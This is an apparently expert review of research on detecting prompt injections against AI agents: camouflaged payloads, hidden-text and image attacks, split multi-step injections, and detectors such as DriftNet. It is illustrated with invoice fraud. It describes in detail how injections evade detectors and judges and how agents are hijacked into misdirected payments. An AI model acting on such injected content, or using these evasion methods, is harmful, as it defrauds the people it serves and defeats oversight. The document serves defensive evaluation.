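The Gemini result suggests that many of Gemini's misses came from a lack of suitable examples, a gap that better training can close. Some of Pai's attacks also leave evidence in the document. In one example from *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026), a document describes a fund's risk as medium-high and lists the reasons, but the planted commentary dismisses that rating as too cautious and calls the risk low. A careful reader could notice the conflict without opening another file. Examples would help much less with the notice of changed bank details, because it conflicts with nothing on the invoice.

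Pai does not report how many clean documents the detector flagged before or after the change. Some of the improvement on Gemini could come from the detector flagging expert recommendations in general. Similarly, a detector given a fraudulent bank notice as an example would probably start flagging legitimate ones.

The added examples also came from the same three fields as the test attacks. A harder test would leave out, say, the legal example and measure detection on legal documents, much as Fomin left out whole datasets. Without that test, a company in another field can't tell whether it would see a similar improvement or need to collect its own examples.

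### How far the study can be trusted

Pai's abstract describes a blind spot in "standard detectors", but the main detector in the study was a prompt with five examples. The study included no classifier trained to find injections, such as PromptGuard 2 or PIGuard. PromptGuard 2 might well do badly on camouflaged text, since Meta narrowed it to explicit jailbreak techniques, but the study didn't measure how badly. Ravia (2025), whose company sells a competing safeguard, reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Microsoft's deployed injection classifier failed to flag the email in EchoLeak, a 2025 demonstration attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

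Both models were more than a year old when Pai published the study, so it provides limited evidence about current agents, which run on much stronger models. The models' age matters less for detectors, since companies still use small models to screen tool outputs.

The sample is also small. The 135 camouflaged trials are three versions of each of 45 tasks, and versions of the same task are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always did, Gemini's 55.6% detection rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 69%.

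Some of the reported counts don't add up. The 122 missed and 14 caught injections on Llama make 136, one more than the number of trials. Pai also reports 118 high-confidence misses and 12 low-confidence ones, which makes 130 misses instead of 122. The Llama detection rate for camouflaged payloads is 9.7%, 10.4% or 11.1% in different parts of the paper. These errors are far too small to explain an 84-point gap, but they weaken finer comparisons, such as those between detection rates in different fields.

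Pai also reports that camouflaged attacks succeeded 9.9 times as often when three copies of Llama debated an answer as they did against a single copy. The paper doesn't give the single-copy rate used for this comparison. It must be lower than the published single-copy rate of 11.8%, because 9.9 times 11.8% is more than 100%.

### From a missed injection to a wrong answer

On Llama, camouflaged attacks succeeded less often than static ones (11.8% against 18.9%). Wording that hides an instruction from a detector may also make the agent less likely to act on it. On Gemini, however, camouflaged attacks succeeded more often (65.9% against 55.4%).

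These success rates don't account for the detector. Multiplying the share of attacks it misses by the success rate gives a rough estimate of the share that both get past it and succeed. For Llama, this is about 1% of static attacks (6.2% × 18.9%) and 11% of camouflaged ones (90.3% × 11.8%). For Gemini, it is 0% and 29%. The estimate assumes that missed attacks succeed as often as caught ones would have, which Pai does not report. If that is roughly right, camouflage helps the attacker on both models once a detector is in place, even though it makes the attack itself weaker on Llama.

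Pai's follow-up study of defences measured attack success again on the same 45 tasks, with new camouflaged payloads and a single static template, and added a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Model, with no defence | Static attacks that succeeded | Camouflaged attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.9% | 21.1% |

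Claude Haiku never followed the overt order in 90 trials, but it followed 13 of 90 camouflaged injections. This suggests that training a model to ignore overt commands does not fully protect it from injections that pursue the same goal in professional language.

The Gemini figures show how unstable these rates are. Camouflaged attacks on Gemini succeeded 65.9% of the time in the first study and 21.1% in the second, on the same model and tasks. The payloads had changed, and in both studies a language model judged whether each attack had worked, without a human check. Pai does not explain the drop. The second paper also interprets Gemini's results as stronger resistance to overt orders, although its own figures show overt orders working more often.

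In the follow-up, finance was the most exposed field on all three models. Between 27% and 33% of camouflaged attacks succeeded there, though each rate comes from only 30 trials. Finance had the narrowest detection gap in the first study, so a company paying suppliers can't assume its agent is safer just because detectors do somewhat better in finance.

### Camouflage in real documents

Both of these studies used documents written for the experiments. In *PARSE*, Pai planted camouflaged injections in excerpts from real documents: company filings, US federal rules, medical and scientific abstracts, and engineers' reports on software failures. An undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 agent followed the injection in 31 of 122 tasks (25.4%).

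The proposed defence includes a scorer, also run on Claude Haiku, that takes into account which field a document comes from. It rates each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an injection. Planted sentences averaged 0.406 and legitimate ones 0.019. Among 104 legitimate sentences with words such as "shall" or "must", the average was 0.022 and none reached 0.6, the threshold for high risk. At least in this test, the commanding tone of legal and financial prose caused few false alarms.

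But only 42.2% of the planted sentences reached the threshold. The payloads averaged nearly five sentences, so flagging every document with at least one high-risk sentence might catch more than 42% of the attacks, but Pai doesn't report that figure. The scores come from the 84 documents with usable records, which are not a random subset.

Another Claude model wrote the planted text, while the documents around it were real. The scorer may have responded to the difference in style as well as the attack, and that difference would be missing if a person had copied the payload from a genuine document. Pai also assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the defence.

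PARSE uses these scores to rewrite suspicious sentences in documents it classifies as directive, while keeping the facts it has extracted. Less directive documents get a plain rewrite. With PARSE in place, the agent followed 19 of the 122 injections (15.6%). It completed 86.9% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 91.8% without any defence. The reduction in successful injections is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven comparisons Pai made.

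Rewriting every document in neutral language had been the most consistent defence in the follow-up study, where it cut camouflaged attacks by 55% to 84%. It made almost no difference in the real documents, where the agent still followed 24.6% of the injections. The agent also completed only 82.8% of its tasks, partly because the rewriting removed figures it needed.

PARSE avoids some of that damage by protecting facts, but Pai acknowledges that it will also protect a planted claim if it records the claim as a fact. A supplier's new account number looks like a fact, so the accounts-payable agent would receive it intact.

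### Tactics shared between fields

A competition provides some evidence that not every profession needs its own detector, although Pai's results might suggest otherwise. Lambda, an AI cloud computing company, ran the contest with the University of California, Berkeley. Each of the 22 teams built an attacking agent and a defending agent. All of them used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and the final round covered 21 scenarios the teams had not seen.

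Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorts 1,433 successful attacks into ten clusters by their rhetorical approach. Four of the clusters, containing 664 attacks (46%), each included successes in several scenarios, and together they covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. One tactic, inventing a prior approval, worked on both an agent that reviews expenses and one that reorders industrial supplies. The other six clusters were each concentrated in a single scenario, so many attacks depended on their setting.

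The clustering is hard to check. Lambda's post doesn't explain how the company grouped the attacks, and it described the dataset and full analysis as "coming soon". *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), the research paper on the competition, reports 3,439 attacker wins in 17,584 battles but doesn't present the clusters or explain how 1,433 of the wins were selected. Lambda also has an interest in the conclusion, because it wrote the scenarios and promotes the resulting benchmark as a way to test agents. A win in the contest means that the defending agent produced a forbidden output, which doesn't show whether a separate detector would have flagged the attack.

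One experiment in the paper does support the idea of shared tactics. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defending agent's prompt, telling it to trust the main document over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 battles to none in a scenario with forged review scores for a conference paper, and from 10 of 45 to none in one where the attacker claimed special authority over a merchant in a game. The same instruction stopped false claims of authority in both, though academic reviewing and game shops share little vocabulary. Attacks that drew out a previous user's password succeeded in 18 of 45 battles with or without the instruction.

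If the accounts-payable agent followed that instruction and always trusted the older information, it would keep paying into closed accounts, because an honest change of bank details also contradicts the earlier record. In a small trial on harmless requests, the agents gave helpful answers 22 times out of 30 without the paragraph and 23 times with it. But the saved records omit the questions, so it is unclear whether any involved a genuine correction.

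The winning attacks also worked far more often on a small model than on current leading ones. In a scenario where the attacker controls an invoice that a restocking agent reads, gpt-oss-20b placed a wildly inflated order in 44 of 50 battles. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in none of their 45. Against an agent that reviews expense claims, attacks succeeded in 37 of 50 battles with gpt-oss-20b and 2 of 45 with the other three models. With so few battles per model, the true rates for the stronger models could still be several percent.

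Together, the studies support building a detector's examples around tactics, such as a claimed approval or a forged correction, and writing each one in the language of several fields. Neither Pai nor Lambda tested whether a detector that learns a tactic in one field recognises it in another.

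## Injections without an explicit instruction or outside the text

An attacker who camouflages a payload still has to argue for something in words. Attackers can also state a false fact without an argument, hide the text from people, or put the attack in an image. The input to a text classifier is different in each case.

| Case | Example | What a text classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | An invoice gives a false account number | The number, which looks like any other account number |
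| Text hidden from people | An order in white letters on a white background | The whole order if it scans the same text as the agent, or nothing if an earlier step removed it |
| Manipulation through an image | An order inside a picture, or tiny changes to its pixels | Only the text around the picture, unless other software captions it or extracts its words |

### Hidden text and images

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a given view of a document shows the injection from whether a reader could understand it once exposed. A browser doesn't display an HTML comment, for example, but an agent or a classifier that reads the page's source receives it. Hiding text from people therefore doesn't by itself hide it from a detector.

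Hidden text interferes with human review. If a detector flags an invoice for white-on-white text, the clerk who opens it sees an ordinary invoice and may dismiss the alarm. The review screen therefore has to show the text the agent received. Even then, the clerk may not understand an encoded or foreign-language instruction. Chang and colleagues also point out that an agent may be able to interpret languages and encodings that its detector cannot.

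A text filter can miss an attack contained in an image. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a filter that receives only a harmless message while the model reads a harmful request in the attached picture. Optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts words from images, can help if the words are legible, but not if the attacker has only adjusted pixels, because there may be no words to extract.

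### What WAInjectBench tested

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on all three cases, using six published attacks on web-browsing agents. The text dataset has 991 malicious passages and 2,707 harmless ones, drawn from comments, emails, image captions and page text. Two people checked each malicious passage for an explicit instruction. Both found one in 601 passages, and the other 390 were counted as having none. The image dataset has 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, including single pictures and screenshots of whole pages.

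The benchmark covers twelve detectors, six for text and six for images. One text detector is PromptGuard 2, and another is a classifier built on text embeddings. PromptArmor prompts GPT-4o to judge whether a passage contains an injection. Known-answer detection instructs a model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the passage, and flags the passage if the model fails. DataSentinel uses the same test with a model fine-tuned against a simulated attacker. The image detectors include two prompted models, a fine-tuned model, a classifier built on image embeddings, and JailGuard, which alters an image slightly and checks whether a model's description changes. Each group also includes an ensemble that flags an input if any other detector in the group flags it.

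The table gives the highest detection rate that any single detector achieved on each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Best text detector | Best image detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Forum posts and software issue reports | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| VPI | Pop-ups, emails and messages | 95.6% on page text, 54.8% on emails and messages | 93.8% |
| EIA | A faint form field that collects personal data | 100% with an instruction, 0% without | 77.6% |
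| Pop-up | Dialog boxes for the agent to click | 0.9% | 75.5% |
| VWA-Adv | Pixels in a product photo, so that captioning software describes it falsely | 40.4% with an instruction, 8.3% without | 13.1% on photos, 8.5% on screenshots |
| WebInject | Pixels across a whole page | Not tested | 6.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that some detectors have moderate to high accuracy on explicit instructions and visible image changes, but largely fail when the instruction is absent or the image change is imperceptible. The ensemble of text detectors caught 17 of the 390 passages without an instruction (4%, with counts derived from the published rates) and flagged 1.7% of harmless passages.

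The result for explicit instructions is less consistent. The ensemble caught 288 of those 601 passages (48%), but only 3 of the 216 from the Pop-up attack. It caught 74% of the rest. The researchers attribute the pop-up misses to surrounding text that obscures the instruction. Another possible reason is that requests to click a button are normal on web pages, so a detector is less likely to flag them.

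EIA puts its text in a form field that is nearly invisible to people. PromptGuard 2 still caught all 62 passages that contained an instruction, but it caught none of the 186 without one. The wording clearly matters, though the instruction may not be the only cause, because the two groups also differ in tone. An example with an instruction is an alarmed demand in capital letters, while one without is a plain label saying that the field is the right place for an address.

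A smaller test used WASP posts rewritten to remove explicit instructions while keeping their aim. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. The 70.2% doesn't match the 60.7% in the main results. The paper also doesn't report whether the rewritten posts still worked on an agent, so some of the drop could come from attacks that had become harmless.

Training on one attack didn't help detect the others. After training on WASP, the text-embedding classifier caught 90% of WASP posts but nothing from any other attack.

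The image ensemble flagged 12.8% of WebInject screenshots and 16.8% of clean ones, so it did not detect the attack. WebInject requires access to the parameters of the agent's model, which makes it a smaller threat to a company that uses a closed model. However, one version of VWA-Adv works without that access.

### What tests from 2026 add

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang et al., 2026) retested the image attacks from WAInjectBench with a new detector that combines two checks. The first measures how abruptly brightness changes at each pixel and raises a flag if the variance of those values across the image is unusually low. The second runs OCR on the image and on a copy with its near-white areas inverted, which can expose pale text on a white background. It then searches the extracted text for wording typical of commands, links and requests for passwords.

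SnapGuard caught 53% of the WebInject screenshots and 75% of the altered VWA-Adv photos, while a prompted GPT-4o caught 0% and 4%. This partly revises the earlier finding, because some changes that people can't see do leave measurable traces. But SnapGuard caught only 13% of the screenshots that contained VWA-Adv photos, and it flagged 14% of clean screenshots. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard's robustness with random noise, not with an attacker who knew what it measured.

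Existing text detectors can also be run on text that OCR extracts from screenshots. When tested this way, Meta's PromptGuard caught 55% of EIA screenshots and none of the other attacks. OCR therefore doesn't help if the detector would miss the same words on a web page. Inverting the near-white areas of screenshots was more useful. It raised SnapGuard's average detection rate from 57% to 66% and its average false-positive rate from 8% to 9%.

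Detectors trained on screenshots can do well when the instruction is visible. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for the AI search company Perplexity, mostly on injections found on live websites. It reached an F1 score of 93.3 out of 100 with a 6.1% false-positive rate, compared with 78.7 and 28.1% for the best prompted model they tested on screenshots. They kept a page only if language models classified it as containing an instruction in at least four of six votes, and only if the injection appeared in the screenshot. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well the detector handles false facts or invisible changes.

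*DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studied phone agents that choose among options, such as by picking the cheapest hotel. The researchers placed text over one option in a screenshot to steer the agent towards it. A prompted image detector caught 97.0% to 99.7% of the overlays that told the agent to override its task, but only 18.2% of the plainest ones. The plainest overlays may still have asked the agent to choose the item, so the result is more about milder wording than about text with no instruction at all.

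Milder wording also worked better on some of the stronger models. In one simulated setup, GPT-5.2 switched to the attacker's option in 14.1% of runs with the plainest overlay and 3.8% with the one that combined several override techniques. Like Claude Haiku in Pai's experiments, it resisted overt orders better than quieter ones. Qwen3-VL, an open model, showed the opposite pattern, switching in 18.7% of runs with the plainest overlay and 49.8% with the combined one.

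These attacks can also look like better performance to a company that monitors only completed tasks. In one configuration, the combined overlay raised the share of tasks in which the agent made a choice from 42.0% to 72.4%, but it also steered 45.8% of runs to the attacker's option.

Image-level fixes were unreliable. Adding noise to screenshots cut the attack success rate from 52.2% to 41.3% in one configuration but raised it from 45.8% to 60.0% in another. Attacks that changed only pixels succeeded much less often than text overlays. They worked in about 3% to 9% of runs, and some of those successes may be ordinary variation in the agent's choices.

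### Is a false account number an injection?

One of the VWA-Adv captions without an instruction only states a false price. Liu and colleagues count it as a prompt injection, but in their prompt for PromptArmor they ask the model whether the text contains "a prompt injection or malicious instruction", and it could reasonably answer no. Some of the recorded failures therefore reflect a disagreement about what the detector should look for.

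Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether it includes an invoice that gives a false account number but contains no instruction. One approach defines an injection as an instruction placed in data. *Attention Tracker* (2024) defines it as an attacker inserting an instruction that makes the system carry out a different task from the user's. Under this definition, the invoice is a false record and not an injection, because an agent that pays it is still doing the user's task. *ToxicRAG* (2026) similarly treats planted misinformation as related to prompt injection but distinct from it.

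Defining prompt injection by its form is practical because people can often label a passage by reading it, without investigating who sent it or whether it is true. The definition also identifies a specific weakness that engineers can try to fix, which is that language models fail to separate instructions from data. False invoices can work without this weakness. They fooled clerks long before AI agents existed, and an agent that never followed an instruction in an invoice could still pay a false one.

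The other approach defines an injection by its effect, as outside content that gives someone control over the agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) requires a defence to protect the integrity of consequential actions, including payments. *MetaPI* (2026) includes attacks that change the recipient or amount of a payment the agent was already going to make. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts untrusted data disguised as trusted data as a form of indirect injection, and reports that it got past defences that stopped nearly all injected instructions.

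The main argument for this approach is that the company loses the same money whether or not the injected text contains an instruction. If it counts only injected instructions, it could record no successful attacks while fraudsters redirect its payments. A sentence's form is also a poor guide to its effect. Chang and colleagues note that the same sentence can be content to summarise in one task and a legitimate command in another. An account number is only information when the clerk asks the agent to list invoices, but it determines where the money goes when the clerk asks the agent to pay them.

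A definition of injection by its effect has to allow for legitimate influence, since a supplier's invoice is supposed to affect what the agent pays. *MetaPI* distinguishes participants, whose content the task relies on, from bystanders, whose content the agent encounters incidentally. An unrelated email is a bystander, so it should not change a payment, whatever it claims. A supplier is a participant, so the company also has to know whether the claims in the invoice are true and whether the supplier really made them.

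Defining an injection by its form is fair for scoring a text detector, but its effect is the better basis for judging whether the whole system protects the company's money. A detector with a high detection rate on injected instructions may still miss false account numbers, because that rate doesn't measure them.

As with the notice of changed bank details, a detector can't recognise a false account number from the invoice alone. Showing it the clerk's request and the company's rules as well doesn't help, because they are the same whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster.

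To tell a fraudulent invoice from a genuine one, the detector needs information from a record that outsiders can't change, such as the account the supplier agreed with the company. If the invoice lists a different account, the supplier may have changed banks, so someone has to confirm the change through a channel the sender of the invoice doesn't control, such as a phone number already on file.

The record is useful only while the documents it is meant to check cannot change it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes fabricated facts that contain no instruction but that an agent saves as lasting knowledge. If the accounts-payable agent can update supplier records from incoming email, a fraudster could send one message that changes the agreed account and then a false invoice that matches it.

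## Injections spread over several steps

A multi-step injection spreads its parts or effects over several tool outputs, actions or sessions. For example, a fraudster might send one message that gets a supplier's record changed, then a second with a matching invoice. Each message looks ordinary on its own, and a detector that scores one output at a time can't connect them.

### Four forms

| Form | Accounts-payable example | What a detector would have to connect |
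|---|---|---|
| Divided instruction | One email mentions an account, and a later one asks for open invoices to go to the account mentioned earlier | The two emails |
| Delayed action | The agent reads a planted request, matches several invoices correctly, then schedules one payment to the wrong account | The request and the later payment |
| Partial hijack | The agent changes a supplier's contact address because an email asked it to, realises its mistake and returns to the invoices | The email and one wrong action among many correct ones |
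| Persistence in memory | The agent saves a false payment term as a note and relies on it in next month's run | The note and the email it came from |

A divided instruction arrives in pieces, so no single output contains the whole attack. In a delayed action or a partial hijack, the planted text may arrive whole, so a detector may still catch it on entry. These two forms are mainly a problem for monitors that watch the agent's actions, because most of those actions are correct. A partial hijack can also do lasting harm, because the agent's recovery doesn't reverse a payment it has already made.

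Agents do act on injected instructions that are split into parts. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 61.4% across seven models, compared with 32.8% for an attack that kept its instruction whole.

Splitting up an attack has also worked outside the laboratory. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent did roughly 80–90% of the work. Over many sessions, the attackers persuaded the agent that it was doing authorised security testing. They gave it tasks directly, so this was not an indirect injection, but as with split injections, checks on single messages failed because each step looked harmless.

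### Why separate scores fail

Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads *N* outputs and the detector gives them scores *s*₁ to *s*_*N*. With a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm only if

max(*s*₁, …, *s*_*N*) > τ.

If every output scores below the threshold τ, the detector flags nothing, even if many of the scores come close.

A lower threshold would catch weaker signs of an attack, but it would also flag more harmless outputs. If the false-positive rate rose to 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in the earlier example of 20 harmless outputs would rise from 18% to 64%.

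Adding the scores together has a similar problem. Harmless outputs rarely score exactly zero, so a long harmless run can have a higher total than a short hijacked one. For example, 40 harmless outputs that average 0.05 add up to 2, while two parts of an attack that score 0.4 each add up to only 0.8.

Both remedies also assume that each part of the attack shows some sign of it. But the email that mentions an account may score the same as an honest remittance notice. No formula for combining the scores can help then, because the scores don't preserve what the emails said. The detector has to read the emails together or keep enough information about each one to compare them later.

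### What joining the outputs costs

Joining all the outputs into one text lets a detector score them together, but the text soon exceeds the input limits of most small classifiers. A model with a larger limit needs much more compute to process the longer text, because standard attention compares every token with every other token.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Joined, they make 6,144 tokens, which require about 37.7 million pairwise comparisons in each layer of the model. Scoring the messages separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. To stop an attack in progress, the detector would have to rescore the joined text after each new message. Without reusing earlier work, those 24 passes add up to about 321 million comparisons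 per layer.

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler avoid most of this computation by encoding each message separately and having a second, smaller model read the results in order. Their detector reached an F1 score of 0.939 on 14,038 conversations, but the test covered users trying to jailbreak a chatbot, not injections in tool outputs. The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, so it would lose an injection whose effects appeared after more messages than that.

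There are drawbacks besides the computing power needed. Azarafrooz, who works for the security company Intrinsec AI, compared three ways of showing the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, records of an agent's sessions: each session alone, all the sessions joined in order, or a selection of up to 50 messages. The test had 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. A second version of the attacks used wording adapted to get past the judge when it read each session alone.

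| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, adapted wording | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, attack-like cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions joined | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The judge caught fewer attacks when it read the sessions joined together than when it read them separately, even though the joined log gave it strictly more information. The logs fit easily, with the longest filling only about 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages carry little weight among many harmless ones. Harmless-looking pieces in a joined log can also combine into an injection aimed at the judge itself.

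When the judge read the joined log with the adapted wording, it still caught 5 of the 12 attacks it had missed when reading each session alone, but it missed 6 that it had caught in the separate sessions. Using both methods would have caught 19 attacks, as many as the judge caught from the selected messages, but would have raised a false alarm on at least 9 of the 14 attack-like cases.

The selection compares each new message with examples that comply with the agent's policy and keeps only messages that don't closely resemble them. Once it holds more than 50, it merges the most similar ones. But the attack scenarios contained at most 40 messages, so this limit was never reached and can't have caused the improvement on them. The gain must come from leaving out ordinary messages or from the judge's prompt, which Azarafrooz also changed.

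The sample is too small to rank the three methods with confidence. The 95% interval for 19 of 26 runs from 54% to 86%, and for 14 of 26 from 35% to 71%. The scenarios are synthetic, and Anthropic made both the judge and the model that adapted the attacks. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that a large context window solves the problem.

### A dataset with a label for every step

*DriftNet* detects injections from the log of an agent's run. Like the Zscaler detector, it encodes each step separately, then passes the sequence to a small model. Training it required logs that marked where an injection entered and which actions it changed.

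They built these themselves. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, describe 12,536 trajectories with 71,024 labelled steps, covering agents for email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Each step records the agent's stated reasoning, the tool it called, the arguments it passed and the output it received. Every step has one of four labels:

- benign (B), for a step that serves the user's task
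- injection point (I), for a step whose output contains an injection the agent later acts on
- hijacked (H), for an action that serves the attacker
- failed injection (F), for a step whose output contains an injection the agent refuses

The order of the labels defines each kind of trajectory.

| Kind of trajectory | Number | Order of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | 4,000 | B throughout |
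| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 1,500 | B throughout |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | B…, I, H… |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | B…, I, one or two H, B… |
| Delayed action | 900 | B…, I, B…, H, B… |
| Resisted attack | 1,500 | B…, F, B… |

In a banking example, a customer asks about a loan and its fees. The fee lookup returns the fees along with a false policy notice that names an outside address. The agent acts on the notice and adds the address as a beneficiary. Adding a beneficiary is a normal banking action, and it is wrong here only because the customer never asked for it.

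The suspicious-looking harmless runs contain requests such as forwarding a document to the company's own audit address, and are included to penalise detectors that react to wording alone. Pinjari and Saint-Germain first checked the dataset with the same language model that had generated it. The model rejected 1,494 of these 1,500 runs, often because it misclassified the harmless requests as attacks. The researchers kept the runs and instead checked a sample of 1,200 trajectories by hand, finding every label correct in 99.6% of them.

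Each attacked trajectory has only one injection point, so the dataset has no examples of an instruction split across sources. It also leaves out attacks that persist in memory. DriftNet's results therefore cover only two of the four forms, delayed actions and partial hijacks.

### How DriftNet reads a trajectory

DriftNet first writes each step's tool name, reasoning, arguments and output as one line of text. An existing sentence encoder, used unchanged, then turns that line into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.

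DriftNet then adds four numbers computed from the arguments of the agent's action. They record whether the arguments contain an email address, whether any address is outside the user's known contacts and their organisations, roughly how many such addresses there are, and whether the arguments contain an unfamiliar web address. They don't include recipients' names. In the loan example, all four are zero at the fee lookup, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. When the agent adds the beneficiary one step later, the outside address changes three of them.

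DriftNet feeds the resulting 772 numbers per step into a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It compresses each step to 256 numbers and adds information about the step's position. Three attention layers then update each step's numbers using those of every other step, earlier or later, so the network can relate a payment at step 6 to an email at step 2.

The network has two outputs. The first is the probability that the agent acted on an injection during the trajectory, which the network computes from the average of all the steps' final representations. The second is one of the four labels for each step. The developers trained both outputs together and gave failed injections extra weight because only 2.1% of steps have that label. The trained part has about 1.8 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in even the smaller PromptGuard 2. The network doesn't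 need access to the agent's model.

If DriftNet flagged an accounts-payable run, the company could use the labels to see which email to distrust and which payments to check. With only a verdict on the whole run, someone would have to search the log to find them.

### Results on partial hijacks and delayed actions

The developers trained DriftNet on 9,081 trajectories and tested it once on 1,722 others that shared no task templates with the training set. It correctly flagged 763 of the 775 attacked trajectories and raised 14 false alarms, which gives

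F1 = 2 × 763 / (2 × 763 + 14 + 12) = 0.983.

A simple baseline, trained on the same data for comparison, uses six surface features, such as the numbers of steps, outside recipients and suspicious keywords. It ignores the order of events.

| Attack pattern | Test trajectories | Caught by the surface baseline | Caught by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
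| Delayed action | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| All attacks | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% |

The baseline does well on full hijacks because everything after the injection serves the attacker, which leaves many surface signs. DriftNet's advantage is almost entirely on attacks that cause only one or two wrong actions and so leave few signs. DriftNet also identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked trajectories.

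DriftNet raised 14 false alarms, on 8 of the 525 ordinary runs (1.5%) and 6 of the 204 suspicious-looking ones (2.9%). It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks, while the baseline flagged 17.0% of them. Six of the 14 false alarms were in web browsing, where harmless tasks often involve unfamiliar addresses. An accounts-payable agent that regularly hears from new suppliers could have the same problem unless someone keeps its contact list up to date.

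In the test set, 45% of trajectories were attacked. If one in 1,000 runs were hijacked in real use and the error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of DriftNet's alarms would be correct. That may be tolerable for a weekly log review but not for a system that stops payments.

Of the 12 attacks DriftNet missed, 8 were delayed actions, 3 were partial hijacks and 1 was a full hijack. DriftNet gave 11 of them a probability below 0.12, so a modestly lower threshold would not have caught those. In 11 of the 12, the wrong action was internal, such as freezing a card or moving an email, and didn't involve an outside address.

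In 9 of the 12, the output labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. *DriftNet* attributes these misses at least partly to errors in the generated data, which is plausible. But 9 of 775 is 1.2%, about three times the error rate found in the manual check, and it excludes any flawed attacks that DriftNet caught. A false account number on an invoice would also look like a routine tool result with no instruction, so some of these misses may resemble real attacks more closely than the explanation suggests.

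The four extra features wouldn't help with that invoice either. They check for email and web addresses, so a payment to an unfamiliar bank account leaves them all at zero. Banking had the lowest detection rate of the five fields, at 95.5%.

### What else could explain the scores

A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated every trajectory, and its output contains patterns that a detector can learn instead of the attacks. The most serious pattern involves the invented people and companies. Because of the order in which the generation jobs ran, most of these identities in four of the five fields appear in only one kind of trajectory. A simple lookup that matches a test run's identities to the training data, without reading what the agent did, reached 86.1% accuracy on one split of the data and 86.9% on the split used to test DriftNet. Always guessing the more common answer would give about 55%.

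DriftNet's four extra features can't capture this pattern, but its text embeddings can, because names and addresses appear in the text. In the email runs, all kinds of trajectory share the same identities, and the lookup's accuracy falls to 47.7%. DriftNet still detected 98.7% of attacks on email agents, with false alarms on 0.5% of the other runs, so identities can't explain its success there, though they may have helped in the other four fields.

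Other patterns remain in the email runs. Across the dataset, 28.9% of the injected outputs name an address at the same invented domain, and about three-quarters of the suspicious-looking harmless runs mention $5,000. The injection's position is also predictable. It is nearly always at step 2 in partial hijacks and delayed actions, and at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks. Anyone who knew the attack type could find about 95% of the injection points from position alone, which makes DriftNet's 98.7% less impressive.

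The agent's stated reasoning may make the task easier still. Pinjari and Saint-Germain instructed the generator to have the agent explain what was wrong when it recovered from a partial hijack, and to give specific reasons when it resisted an attack. Those refusals average 54 words, while the reasoning at a typical step is about one sentence. DriftNet reads this reasoning, so it may recognise some partial hijacks because the agent has described them. This could explain why it does better on partial hijacks than on delayed actions, which don't require the agent to explain what was wrong. Testing DriftNet without the reasoning would show how much it matters.

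Trajectories in the dataset have 3 to 11 steps, so the delay between an injection and its effect lasts only a few steps. An accounts-payable run could involve hundreds of steps, with a day's invoices between a planted email and the payment it affects. The developers haven't tested DriftNet on runs that long or against an attacker who adapts to it.

They also haven't tested DriftNet on logs from agents in real use. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors failed when they moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo runs, which is some reason for caution. AgentDojo is also a simulation, so real logs could differ even more. DriftNet's scores are good evidence that a small model can learn to connect steps in this dataset, but weak evidence that it would do so on a company's logs.

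### Judging actions as they happen

DriftNet's developers tested it on finished logs. Used that way, it could flag a misdirected payment only after the agent had sent it, which may help the company recover the money but can't stop the payment. They suggest that DriftNet could score a log as it grows during a run, but they haven't tried this. The task would be harder because the network couldn't use later steps to interpret earlier ones. If a partial hijack becomes apparent only when the agent admits a mistake, a live version would detect it too late to prevent it.

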